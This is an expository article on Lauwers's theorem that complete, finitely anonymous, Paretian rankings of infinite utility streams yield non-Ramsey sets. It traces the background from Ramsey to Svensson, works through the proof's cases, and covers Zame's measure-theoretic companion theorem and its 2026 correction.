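# Lauwers's non-Ramsey set theorem: why equitable rankings of infinite utility streams cannot be constructed

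## Ranking infinite futures: what was known before the theorem, 1928 to 2003

In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, the economist Luc Lauwers (2009) proved that any complete ranking of infinite futures that treats all generations alike and counts gains in well-being as improvements yields a non-Ramsey set, a highly irregular collection of infinite sets of whole numbers. Proving that such a set exists requires a strong form of the Axiom of Choice, the principle that one can pick an element from every set in any collection of nonempty sets at once, even with no rule for picking. Standard mathematics includes this axiom, so the rankings exist, but their dependence on it means that nobody can write one down and prove that it works.

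The theorem belongs to the economics of intergenerational equity, which studies how a society should weigh the interests of people who live at different times when it makes decisions such as how much to save or how fast to cut down a forest. Economists describe a possible future by a *utility stream*, an infinite list of numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) with one number for the well-being of each generation. An *ordering* of streams, which many papers call a "social welfare order", is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two streams, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

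### The case for treating generations alike

Utilitarians asked for equal treatment of generations long before anyone tried to formalise it. William Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that, seen impartially, the date of a person's life "cannot affect the value of his happiness". Sidgwick allowed giving posterity less weight only because the effects of present actions on people in the distant future, and even their existence, are less certain.

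In economics the idea goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and refused to discount, that is, to give later enjoyment less weight merely because it comes later. He called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

Without discounting, the total utility of an endless future is usually infinite, and two infinite totals cannot show which of two plans is better. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up over all time the amount by which a plan falls short of it. Some plans have a finite shortfall, and the best plan is the one with the smallest. Under that plan, the rate of saving times the marginal utility of money equals the gap between Bliss and the present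 rate of enjoyment. On Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. The method cannot rank every pair of streams, however. If Bliss is 1, the streams (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, ...) both have infinite shortfalls, so the method cannot rank them, although every generation is better off in the first.

Discounting removes the difficulty by multiplying the utility of generation t by αᵗ⁻¹, for some fixed α between 0 and 1, which makes the total of any bounded stream finite. Ramsey used such weights later in the same paper, and Tjalling Koopmans afterwards derived the discounted sum from five postulates about rankings. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives an example in which discounting favours destroying a forest that a society lives off. The society can cut at a rate the forest survives, which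 gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations hold back and receive 0.1 each, the next n cut at full capacity and receive 1 each, and all later generations receive 0. With modest discounting and a suitable n, the discounted average of the second plan is about 0.30, so it ranks above the first. A more patient planner, with α closer to 1, also destroys the forest, but later.

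### Finite anonymity and the Pareto conditions

The formal counterpart of Ramsey's principle is *finite anonymity*, which requires that rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leave a stream exactly as good. So (3, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 3, 0, 0, ...) must tie. A discounted sum violates this condition because it ranks the first stream higher.

Without the restriction to finitely many generations, a ranking would also have to ignore rearrangements that move infinitely many generations. The streams (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. The ranking would have to tie them, even though only generation 1 differs, and it is better off in the second.

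The Pareto conditions, which express the idea that gains count, come in several strengths:

- Under *strong Pareto*, a stream is better if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off. So (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) must beat (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).
- Under *intermediate Pareto*, a stream is at least as good if no generation is worse off, and better if infinitely many generations are also better off. So (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) must beat the stream of zeros, but (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) may tie with it.
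- Under *weak Pareto*, in the version that Lauwers uses, a stream is at least as good if no generation is worse off, and better if every generation is better off. So (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) must beat the stream of zeros, but (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) may tie with it.

Strong Pareto implies intermediate Pareto, which implies weak Pareto. An *equitable ordering* is an ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and a stated Pareto condition.

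### Two impossibility theorems

Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) examined what various sets of axioms imply about impatience. One result, which Diamond credited to Yaari, is that no ordering of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. Continuity means that small changes in a stream cannot overturn a ranking, so if streams that all tie with x come arbitrarily close to a stream y, then y also ties with x. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between their utilities at any single date (strictly, the supremum of the gaps).

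A single stream shows the clash. Generation 1 has utility 0, and the later generations come in blocks, where block N consists of N generations with utilities 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For any block, we can reshuffle the utilities so that generation 1 gets the 1 from the top of the block and each member of the block drops by 1/N, which leaves the lowest with 0. This moves finitely many utilities, so by finite anonymity the new stream ties with the old one. As N grows, the losses of 1/N shrink towards zero, and the reshuffled streams approach a stream in which generation 1 has risen from 0 to 1 and nobody else has lost anything. By continuity this last stream also ties with the original, but by strong Pareto it is better. Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, later strengthened the theorem by replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto.

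Continuity is the obvious condition to give up, because it is a technical condition, unlike the other two, which are ethical, and because what it requires depends on how one measures distance. Lauwers points out that every ordering is continuous under the discrete topology, which in effect puts all distinct streams equally far apart.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) therefore dropped continuity and asked whether a function could represent an ordering with finite anonymity and strong Pareto by assigning higher real numbers to better streams. They proved that none can. Such an ordering has too many levels to fit on the real line, which can be shown using only streams of zeros and ones. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has utility 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r)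 be the same stream with a single 0 raised to 1. Strong Pareto ranks y(r) above x(r), so the function would have to give y(r) a higher number, leaving an interval between the two numbers.

For any real number s larger than r, the stream x(s) has infinitely many more ones than x(r), while y(r) has only one more. If x(s) has a 0 where y(r) has that extra 1, the 1 can be swapped into a place where x(s) also has a 1, and x(s) then dominates. So x(s) is better than y(r), and the intervals for r and s do not overlap. There would then be uncountably many separate intervals on the real line, each containing a fraction, which is impossible because there are only countably many fractions.

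However, an ordering does not need a numerical representation. Lexicographic rankings, which compare alternatives on one criterion and turn to the next only to break ties, are familiar examples of orderings without one, and a planner can use them without assigning a number to each stream. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore did not rule out an equitable ordering without such a representation.

### Svensson's existence proof

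Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, had in fact already proved that equitable orderings exist. Zame sketches the argument, which has two steps.

It begins with a partial ranking called the Suppes–Sen grading principle. The principle ranks y above x when some finite reshuffling of y Pareto-dominates x, meaning that after the reshuffling no generation has less than in x and at least one has more. Two streams tie if a finite reshuffling turns one into the other. Neither y = (2, 5, 1, 1, ...) nor x = (4, 2, 1, 1, ...) dominates the other, but swapping the first two entries of y gives (5, 2, 1, 1, ...), which dominates x, so y ranks above x. The ranking is consistent because two finite reshufflings in a row amount to a single one, and because no finite reshuffling of a stream can dominate the original, since the total utility of the generations it moves stays the same.

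The partial ranking is explicit and satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, but it leaves almost all pairs of streams unranked. Zame shows that if all the utilities in two streams are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the rule ranks the pair is zero. One unranked pair is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because each stream has the lower utility at infinitely many dates and a finite reshuffling can change only finitely many of them.

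The remaining step is to extend the partial ranking to a complete one by Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma. Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, state the lemma in the form the argument needs: any partial ranking extends to a complete ranking with the same ties. The extension also keeps every strict preference of the original, so it inherits finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The idea is to take an unranked pair, rank it either way, add whatever follows by transitivity, and move on to another. No single decision leads to a contradiction, but there are uncountably many pairs, and the proof uses the Axiom of Choice because it needs all the decisions together and has no rule for making them.

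### The Axiom of Choice and Dependent Choice

Ernst Zermelo formulated the Axiom of Choice in 1904. Under the axiom, for every collection of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one element from each set. The axiom is unnecessary when a rule defines the function, such as "take the smallest number in each set". When no rule is available, the axiom guarantees that the function exists but does not specify it. The other standard axioms of set theory, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, neither prove nor refute the Axiom of Choice.

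Most working mathematics needs only a weaker principle, *Dependent Choice*. Suppose that from every element of a set one can step to some element of the same set. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms alone guarantee a path of any finite number of steps, each starting where the last one ended. Dependent Choice adds that there is a path with infinitely many steps. This is enough for most of classical analysis, including the proof that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, and Zame observes that formal economics almost never needs more.

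The full Axiom of Choice also covers selections that are not made one after another. For example, all streams of zeros and ones can be sorted into groups, with two streams in the same group if they differ at only finitely many dates. There are uncountably many groups, so choosing from one group at each step will never reach them all. Picking a representative from every group at once takes more than Dependent Choice.

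### A second route, by ultrafilters

Fleurbaey and Michel studied another way to build equitable orderings, which Lauwers also sets out. It compares the totals x₁ + ... + xₙ and y₁ + ... + yₙ up to each finite date n. The result may differ from one date to another, so one has to choose which sets of dates are decisive.

A cautious answer is that a set of dates is decisive only if it contains all but finitely many dates. This gives the utilitarian overtaking criterion, which is explicit but incomplete, because it doesn't rank x against y if each is ahead at infinitely many dates. A *free ultrafilter* makes the ranking complete by sorting all sets of whole numbers into "large" and "small". Every finite set is small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. The stream x then ranks at least as high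 as y when x's total is at least as high as y's on a large set of dates.

This ranking is an equitable ordering. It is complete because the dates at which x is level or ahead and the dates at which y is level or ahead together make up all dates, so at least one of these two sets is large. It is transitive because any two large sets have a large overlap. Finite anonymity holds because a finite reshuffling changes the totals at only finitely many dates, and a finite set of dates is small. Strong Pareto holds because, if one generation gains and none loses, the total is higher at every date from that generation onwards.

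The streams x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) show what the ultrafilter contributes. Their running totals are:

| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The total for x is 1 higher than the total for y at every odd date and equal to it at every even date, so x is at least as good as y whatever the ultrafilter. The streams tie if the set of even dates is large, and x is strictly better if the set of odd dates is large. Free ultrafilters of both kinds exist, and neither finite anonymity nor strong Pareto gives a reason to choose one kind over the other.

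Lauwers considers ultrafilters in which the multiples of every whole number form a large set. This requirement would settle the pair, because it makes the even numbers large and the two streams equal. But suppose that x has the higher total at date 1, y at dates 2 and 3, x at dates 4 to 7, y at dates 8 to 15, and so on, with each spell twice as long as the last. The multiples of any number fall infinitely often into the spells of both streams, so the requirement does not settle how they rank.

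The ultrafilter route also uses the Axiom of Choice, in the usual proof that free ultrafilters exist. Their existence is a weaker assumption than the full axiom, but it does not follow from Dependent Choice.

### The conjecture of 2003

Two proofs that use the Axiom of Choice do not show that every proof must. Lauwers compares the situation to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a compact convex region of ordinary space to itself leaves some point where it was. A well-known proof establishes that the point exists without locating it, and mathematicians later found algorithms that do locate it. Someone might likewise have found a way to construct an equitable ordering. The second route's dependence on ultrafilters did not rule this out, since an equitable ordering might exist even where free ultrafilters do not. Fatalini and Serafin have since proved that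 it is consistent with the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice for a strongly Paretian, finitely anonymous ordering to exist without any free ultrafilter on the whole numbers.

An explicit ordering is easy to find when all utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards. Ranking streams by the utility of their worst-off generation is then complete and satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. This rule fails when utilities can be any number from 0 to 1, because a stream may have no worst-off generation. Ranking by the greatest lower bound instead violates weak Pareto. Every generation is better off in (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) than in (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), yet the greatest lower bound of both streams is 0.

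Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that, for general utilities, an ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity has "no explicit (that is, avoiding the axiom of choice or similar contrivances) description".

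## Lauwers's theorem and its proof, 2006 to 2010

Fleurbaey interested Lauwers in the problem in 1996, seven years before publishing the conjecture with Michel. Lauwers presented a solution in April 2006 at a workshop at CORE, a Belgian research centre, and in July at a social choice conference in Istanbul. The discussion paper followed in February 2009, and the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published the article in 2010. By then Zame had published a companion theorem with a different proof.

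Lauwers's theorem concerns streams in which every utility is 0 or 1. If an ordering of these streams satisfies finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto, then a non-Ramsey set exists.

The theorem for two utility levels extends to any range with at least two levels. Suppose someone has an equitable ordering for a larger range, such as all numbers from 0 to 1. On streams of only 0s and 1s, this ordering is still complete, transitive, finitely anonymous and Paretian, so the theorem applies. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, with the lower in the role of 0 and the higher in the role of 1.

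### Ramsey's theorem and non-Ramsey sets

Non-Ramsey sets take their name from a theorem that Frank Ramsey proved in *On a Problem of Formal Logic*. In the simplest case, suppose someone colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue. However they do it, there is an infinite set of whole numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. For example, if they colour a pair red when its sum is even and blue when it is odd, all pairs of even numbers are red.

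In the general proof, we pick numbers one at a time, starting with 1. Since 1 belongs to infinitely many pairs, it forms pairs of the same colour with infinitely many other numbers. We keep only those numbers. We then take the smallest of them and, among the larger ones, again keep only an infinite set with which it forms pairs of a single colour. Repeating this gives an infinite sequence in which each number forms pairs of one colour with all the numbers after it. That colour is the same for infinitely many members of the sequence, and these members make up the required set.

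Ramsey's theorem also holds for triples and for subsets of any other fixed finite size. Paul Erdős and Richard Rado showed that it fails for infinite subsets if the Axiom of Choice holds. In *Flutters and Chameleons* (2020), the set theorist Adrian Mathias describes a simple counterexample, which he calls a 2-chameleon. Two sets of whole numbers are in the same group if they differ by only finitely many numbers, and the Axiom of Choice makes it possible to pick a representative from every group. A set is red if it differs from its representative by an even number of members, and blue if it differs by an odd number. If the representative is {2, 4, 6, 8, ...}, then {4, 6, 8, ...} is blue because it lacks one number, and {1, 4, 6, 8, ...} is red because it lacks 2 and has 1 instead. Removing a single number always changes the colour, so every infinite set has infinite subsets of both colours,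 namely the set itself and the set without one of its members.

The red sets therefore form a non-Ramsey set, a collection of infinite sets such that every infinite set of whole numbers has an infinite subset inside the collection and another outside it. No collection with a simple definition has this property. This rules out every Borel collection, meaning any collection that we can build from collections in which membership depends on only finitely many whole numbers, using countably many unions, intersections and complements.

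Lauwers remarks that two parts of Ramsey's work conflict. As an economist, Ramsey refused to discount the future. But if an ordering does not discount the future and satisfies intermediate Pareto, it yields a collection for which the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem in logic fails.

### The construction

A stream of zeros and ones can be described by the set of dates at which utility is 1. For example, the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) corresponds to the set of odd numbers. An ordering of streams is therefore also an ordering of sets of whole numbers. For sets, finite anonymity means that replacing finitely many members with equally many non-members gives an equally good set. Intermediate Pareto means that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and better if it has infinitely many extra members.

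Take any infinite set S = {n₁, n₂, n₃, ...}, with its members in increasing order. These members cut the whole numbers from n₁ onwards into blocks. Block B₁ runs from n₁ up to but not including n₂, block B₂ from n₂ up to but not including n₃, and so on. Lauwers forms two sets from alternate blocks:

- S₁ = B₁ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₅ ∪ ...
- S₂ = B₂ ∪ B₄ ∪ B₆ ∪ ...

As streams, S₁ and S₂ describe two possible futures. While the generations in one have utility 1, those in the other have utility 0, and the two futures swap utilities at each date in S.

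If S consists of the powers of two, {1, 2, 4, 8, ...}, then S₁ contains 1, the numbers from 4 to 7, those from 16 to 31, and so on, while S₂ contains 2 and 3, the numbers from 8 to 15, those from 32 to 63, and so on. Each block is so long that the lead changes every time:

| Numbers up to | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of S₁ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Members of S₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 42 |

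Finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto do not determine which of these two futures is better. S₁ has the higher total at infinitely many dates, S₂ has the higher total at infinitely many others, and the totals are equal at infinitely many more (2, 4, 10, 20, 42, ...). Each of these three sets of dates is large under some free ultrafilter, so some ultrafilter orderings rank S₁ higher, some rank S₂ higher and some rank them equal. The proof has to allow for all three cases.

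Let N be the collection of all infinite sets S for which S₁ is worse than S₂. Lauwers shows that every infinite set S has an infinite subset T such that exactly one of S and T is in N. Since S is a subset of itself, every infinite set has infinite subsets both inside and outside N, which is what it means for N to be non-Ramsey.

### The three cases of the proof

The subset T is S with some members dropped. Dropping n₁ removes block B₁, and dropping any later member merges the two blocks on either side of it. T₁ and T₂ are the two sets that the construction forms from T. The symbol "<" means "is worse than", "≤" means "is at most as good as" and "~" means "ties with".

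Suppose first that S₁ is worse than S₂, so that S is in N. Drop n₁. The blocks of T are then B₂, B₃, B₄ and so on, so T₁ is the old S₂, and T₂ is the old S₁ without B₁. Losing B₁ cannot make a set better, by Pareto, so

T₂ ≤ S₁ < S₂ = T₁.

By transitivity T₂ is worse than T₁, which puts T outside N. For the powers of two, T is {2, 4, 8, ...}.

Suppose instead that S₁ is better than S₂. Dropping n₁ again exchanges the two sets, but it may not be enough, because S₁ loses B₁ and may have been only slightly better than S₂. To make up for this, drop a run of later members as well: n₄, n₅ and so on up to some nₘ, where m is odd. The blocks from B₃ to Bₘ merge into one long block that belongs to T₂. As a result, T₂ contains everything in S₁ except B₁, and in addition it contains B₄, B₆ and the other even-numbered blocks up to Bₘ₋₁. Every block has at least one member, so if the run is long enough,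 these additional blocks have at least as many members as B₁. By finite anonymity, S₁ stays exactly as good if the members of B₁ move into places in those blocks. After the move it is a subset of T₂, so T₂ is at least as good as S₁. Meanwhile T₁ is S₂ without the blocks that went to T₂. This gives

T₁ ≤ S₂ < S₁ ≤ T₂,

so T is in N. With the powers of two it is enough to drop 1, 8 and 16, which leaves {2, 4, 32, 64, ...}. The merged block runs from 4 to 31 and has 28 members. This is enough room for the 21 members that S₁ has below 32, and from 32 onwards S₁ and T₂ are identical.

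The remaining possibility is that S₁ and S₂ tie. The set S is then outside N, so T has to be inside it. Drop n₃ and n₄, n₇ and n₈, n₁₁ and n₁₂, and so on (the 2009 text drops n₂, n₃, n₆, n₇, ..., which leaves T outside N). This transfers B₃, B₇, B₁₁ and so on from the first set to the second. So T₁ is S₁ without infinitely many of its members, and T₂ is S₂ with infinitely many new ones. By intermediate Pareto,

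T₁ < S₁ ~ S₂ < T₂,

and T is in N. For the powers of two, T is {1, 2, 16, 32, 256, 512, ...}.

### What each premise contributes

Completeness guarantees that one of the three cases applies. Without it the proof can fail, as it does for the overtaking criterion, which is explicit and satisfies the other premises. For any infinite set of powers of two, each block is at least as long as the number at which it starts. The block therefore has more members than there are whole numbers before it, so the lead keeps changing and the criterion ranks neither set above the other. Hence no infinite subset of {1, 2, 4, 8, ...} is in N, and N is not a non-Ramsey set.

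The proof needs transitivity to join the steps of each chain. Suppose a planner completes the overtaking criterion by declaring a tie whenever it leaves two streams unranked. The resulting rule is explicit, finitely anonymous and strongly Paretian, but not transitive. For the powers of two, S₂ ties with S₁, and it still ties with S₁ after gaining a member that makes it better than before. Again, no infinite subset of {1, 2, 4, 8, ...} is in N.

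Finite anonymity matters only when S₁ is better than S₂. Discounting satisfies all the other premises. If each generation counts half as much as the one before it, a gain of 1 for one generation is worth as much as a gain of 1 for each of the later generations combined. The future whose good times start first is then always better, so S₁ is better than S₂ for every S, and N is empty.

The proof uses Pareto in all three cases, but only the case where S₁ and S₂ tie requires the strict part, under which infinitely many gains make a stream better. Without any Pareto condition, a planner could rank all streams as equally good, and N would again be empty.

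Lauwers also applied the construction outside welfare economics, in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (2010). That paper considers lotteries over the whole numbers that give each number probability zero. The probabilities add up across finitely many disjoint sets, but not across infinitely many. Lauwers collected the sets S for which S₁ has a probability above one half. Removing n₁ from S swaps S₁ and S₂, apart from finitely many numbers, which have probability zero. Exactly one of S and the reduced set therefore belongs to the collection, unless S₁ and S₂ both have probability one half. That case needs a separate step, but any such lottery yields a non-Ramsey set. Economists still use the method, and *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) relies on non-Ramsey sets to show that orderings with certain other equity conditions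 are non-constructive.

### The limit set by the minimum rule

Fleurbaey and Michel's conjecture concerned weak Pareto, and Lauwers points out that the theorem does not hold under this weaker condition for every range of utilities. If the utility levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the minimum rule, which ranks streams by their worst-off generation, is an explicit counterexample. Both S₁ and S₂ contain generations with utility 0, so they always tie under this rule and N is empty. Moving infinitely many generations from 0 to 1 does not break the tie while any generation remains at 0.

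With two utility levels, weak Pareto requires only that (1, 1, 1, ...) rank above (0, 0, 0, ...). Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets*, note that a ranking can satisfy it by placing the stream of zeros below all the others, which may all tie.

The minimum rule requires every stream to have a lowest utility, but some streams have none if the utility levels include all the negative whole numbers. A coding in Dubey and Laguzzi's *Paretian Social Welfare Relations and Baire Property* (2020) makes it possible to extend Lauwers's theorem to weak Pareto in that setting. The coding turns a set of dates into a stream by giving the generations in the set utilities 1, 2, 3, ... in order, and the others −1, −2, −3, ... in order. The set of odd numbers gives (1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...). Adding date 2 to the set gives (1, 2, 3, −1, 4, −2, ...), in which every generation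 is better off except the first, whose utility is unchanged. Swapping the first two utilities gives (2, 1, 3, −1, 4, −2, ...), in which every generation is better off than in the original stream.

The same thing happens whenever a set gains a member, because rearranging the utilities at early dates can always spread the gain over every generation. Weak Pareto and finite anonymity for the coded streams thus together imply strong Pareto for the sets. The coding also preserves finite anonymity, since exchanging a member for a non-member only rearranges finitely many of the assigned utilities. An equitable ordering of streams of positive and negative whole numbers therefore gives an ordering of sets to which Lauwers's proof applies.

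This also covers utilities from 0 to 1, because that interval contains a copy of the integers in order: ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, .... In 2011, Ram Sewak Dubey published a result on the weak Pareto version of the conjecture. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) lists both his result and Lauwers's as derivations of a non-Ramsey set.

The order of the utility levels also matters for a condition slightly stronger than weak Pareto. Under this condition, a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. The minimum rule violates it, because (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) have the same minimum, but *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) gives an explicit numerical ranking that satisfies it for some sets of levels. No numerical ranking satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity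 when the levels contain an ordered copy of the positive and negative whole numbers.

### Mathias's theorem

The converse of Lauwers's theorem cannot be proved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms. Dubey and Laguzzi describe a model of these axioms that contains non-Ramsey sets but no finitely anonymous, intermediate Paretian ordering of streams of zeros and ones. Such an ordering therefore requires more of the Axiom of Choice than a non-Ramsey set does.

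Lauwers's proof does not use the Axiom of Choice. Given the ordering, rules determine N and which members of S to drop (when S₁ is better, one can take the shortest run that is long enough). So if the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice implied that an equitable ordering exists, they would also imply that a non-Ramsey set exists.

The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice are not enough to prove that a non-Ramsey set exists. Both hold in a model that Robert Solovay published in 1970, in which the full Axiom of Choice fails, and Mathias (1977), in *Happy Families*, showed that this model contains no non-Ramsey set. The result dates from 1968, nine years before the full proof appeared. Solovay's construction assumes an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. Yung (2026), in *Every subset of a topological Ramsey space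 is Ramsey*, also assumes one in a new proof that covers a wider class of spaces. Greinecker and Nielsen note that it is still unknown whether a model with Dependent Choice and no non-Ramsey sets requires an assumption this strong.

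## Zame's companion theorem, its correction, and what "no explicit construction" means

Zame reached the same conclusion as Lauwers using probability. The theorem is about the graph of an ordering, the set of all pairs of streams (x, y) in which y is at least as good as x. If the ordering is equitable, its graph is non-measurable, so a randomly drawn pair has no well-defined probability of belonging to it. This holds under weak Pareto when utilities can be any number from 0 to 1, and under strong Pareto when every utility is 0 or 1.

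### The proof for coin flips

Tossing a fair coin for each generation, with utility 1 for heads and 0 for tails, produces a random stream and so gives every Borel set of streams a probability. For any other set, the *inner measure* is the highest probability of a Borel set inside it, and the *outer measure* is the lowest probability of a Borel set that contains it. The set is measurable if the two agree, and their common value is its probability.

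The proof relies on the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, under which a measurable set of streams has probability 0 or 1 if finite reshufflings never move a stream into or out of it. One such set consists of the streams in which the ones outnumber the zeros at infinitely many dates.

To prove the law, we approximate such a set E by a set F that depends only on the first n tosses, for some large n. Swapping the first n tosses with the next n leaves E unchanged but turns F into a set G that depends only on tosses n + 1 to 2n and approximates E equally well. Since F and G depend on different tosses, the probability that a stream belongs to both is the product of their probabilities. This probability is close to P(E), because both sets approximate E, and the product is close to P(E)². Better approximations bring both as close as we like, so P(E) = P(E)², and P(E) must be 0 or 1.

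Suppose that the graph of an equitable ordering is measurable, and draw two streams x and y independently. For a fixed x, reshuffling finitely many utilities in y does not change whether x is better than y, so the probability that x is better than a random y is 0 or 1. Finite reshufflings of x do not change this probability either, so the set of streams x for which it equals 1 also has probability 0 or 1. Hence x is better than y with probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, y is better than x with the same probability. Since both cannot be true, that probability is 0, and almost all pairs tie.

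It follows that some stream z ties with almost every stream. Let J be the set of streams that tie with z, so J has probability 1. By transitivity, the streams in J also tie with one another. Heads and tails are equally likely, so flipping the first toss in every member of J gives another set of probability 1. Two sets of probability 1 must overlap, so J contains some stream together with its flipped version. These two streams tie because both belong to J, but they differ only in the utility of generation 1, so strong Pareto ranks one above the other. This contradiction shows that the graph is not measurable.

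When utilities range from 0 to 1, Zame replaces the flip with a small upward shift, for example adding 1/4ⁿ to the utility of each generation n. About 69% of streams can be shifted this way without any utility exceeding 1. The shift preserves probabilities, and weak Pareto ranks each shifted stream above the original, so the same contradiction follows.

### How the theorem compares with Lauwers's

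When utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame's theorem needs only weak Pareto. Lauwers's theorem uses intermediate Pareto and works with just two utility levels. The coin-flip proof does not work directly under intermediate Pareto, because the flip changes only one generation's utility.

The irregular sets in the two theorems also differ. Dubey and Laguzzi construct a model of the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms (a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold) where every set of real numbers is measurable but a non-Ramsey set exists. Zame's conclusion therefore cannot be derived from Lauwers's without using the ordering itself.

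### The correction

Zame had also presented the first half of the proof as a separate result, Theorem 1, which does not assume that the graph is measurable. It states that in any ranking, complete or not, that ignores finite reshufflings, the set of pairs in which neither stream is better has outer measure 1. In the abstract, Zame describes this as almost all pairs being tied or incomparable.

The theorem is false. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction appeared in *Theoretical Economics* 21(2) in May 2026. They obtain a counterexample by slightly changing Svensson's existence proof. They group each stream with its finite reshufflings and partially rank the resulting classes by the Suppes–Sen principle. Szpilrajn's lemma then extends this to a complete ranking in which no two different classes tie, whereas Svensson used a version of the lemma that can create new ties.

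In the resulting ordering, two streams tie only if one is a finite reshuffling of the other. There are only countably many finite reshufflings, and a random stream y equals any given reshuffling of x with probability zero. Ties therefore have probability zero, so the ordering ranks almost every pair strictly, although it satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

Greinecker and Nielsen also locate the mistake. Zame correctly proved that the set of pairs in which x is better has inner measure zero, as does the set in which y is better. He then concluded that their union has inner measure zero, but the union of two sets with inner measure zero can have positive inner measure. Mathias's 2-chameleon, which colors every set of whole numbers red or blue, gives an example. If coin tosses decide which whole numbers belong to a set, the red sets and the blue sets each have inner measure zero,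 but their union has measure one because it contains every set.

The other theorems still hold because their proofs use this step only after assuming, for contradiction, that the graph is measurable. The two sets of pairs are then measurable. Since both have inner measure zero, they have probability zero, and so does their union.

In the counterexample, the ties form a measurable set of probability zero, although Theorem 1 suggested that they were the source of an equitable ordering's irregularity. The non-measurable set is instead the set of pairs in which x is better, which has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. If this set had a probability, that probability would have to be 1/2 by symmetry and 0 or 1 by the zero–one law.

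The conclusion of Theorem 1 remains true for rankings with a measurable graph, which include the explicit rules that economists use. For example, the overtaking criterion compares the running totals of two streams. If the streams are coin flips, the difference between their totals is a random walk. With probability 1 the lead changes infinitely often, so the criterion does not rank the pair. Ranking streams by their long-run averages also fails to place one above the other, because with probability 1 both averages are 1/2.

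Meanwhile, the false theorem had appeared in the literature on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with infinitely many people. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* (West 2015), a summary on an online forum, paraphrased it as "almost always we can't tell which of two populations is better". Within days a reader, Alex Mennen, objected to the paraphrase, though not to the theorem itself. Mennen pointed out that outer measure 1 does not justify "almost always", because the inner measure could be less than 1, and added that under weak Pareto the inner measure is 0. That is true for equitable orderings, but not for incomplete rankings such as the overtaking criterion, which satisfies weak Pareto and leaves almost every pair unranked.

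Svensson had proved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms plus the Axiom of Choice that equitable orderings exist. Their existence is independent of the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms plus Dependent Choice, a weaker form of the Axiom of Choice. West also wrote, incorrectly, that the independence holds with the full Axiom of Choice.

### What nobody can prove or define

Zame proves the independence result by turning the non-measurable set of pairs into a set of real numbers. For streams of zeros and ones, we can interleave x and y as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and read the result as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Probabilities of sets of pairs then become lengths of sets of numbers, so an equitable ordering yields a non-measurable set of real numbers. In Solovay's model every set of real numbers is measurable, so no equitable ordering exists there. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent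 Choice hold in that model, so they do not imply that an equitable ordering exists. Similarly, hyperbolic geometry satisfies Euclid's other axioms but violates the parallel postulate, so those axioms do not imply it.

This result leaves open whether someone who accepts the full Axiom of Choice could describe a particular equitable ordering. Zame addresses this question using definability. A ranking is definable if some formula in the language of set theory holds for exactly those pairs (x, y) in which y is at least as good as x. The formula may mention a real number and a sequence of ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. This definition covers every rule an economist might write down and many that nobody could compute.

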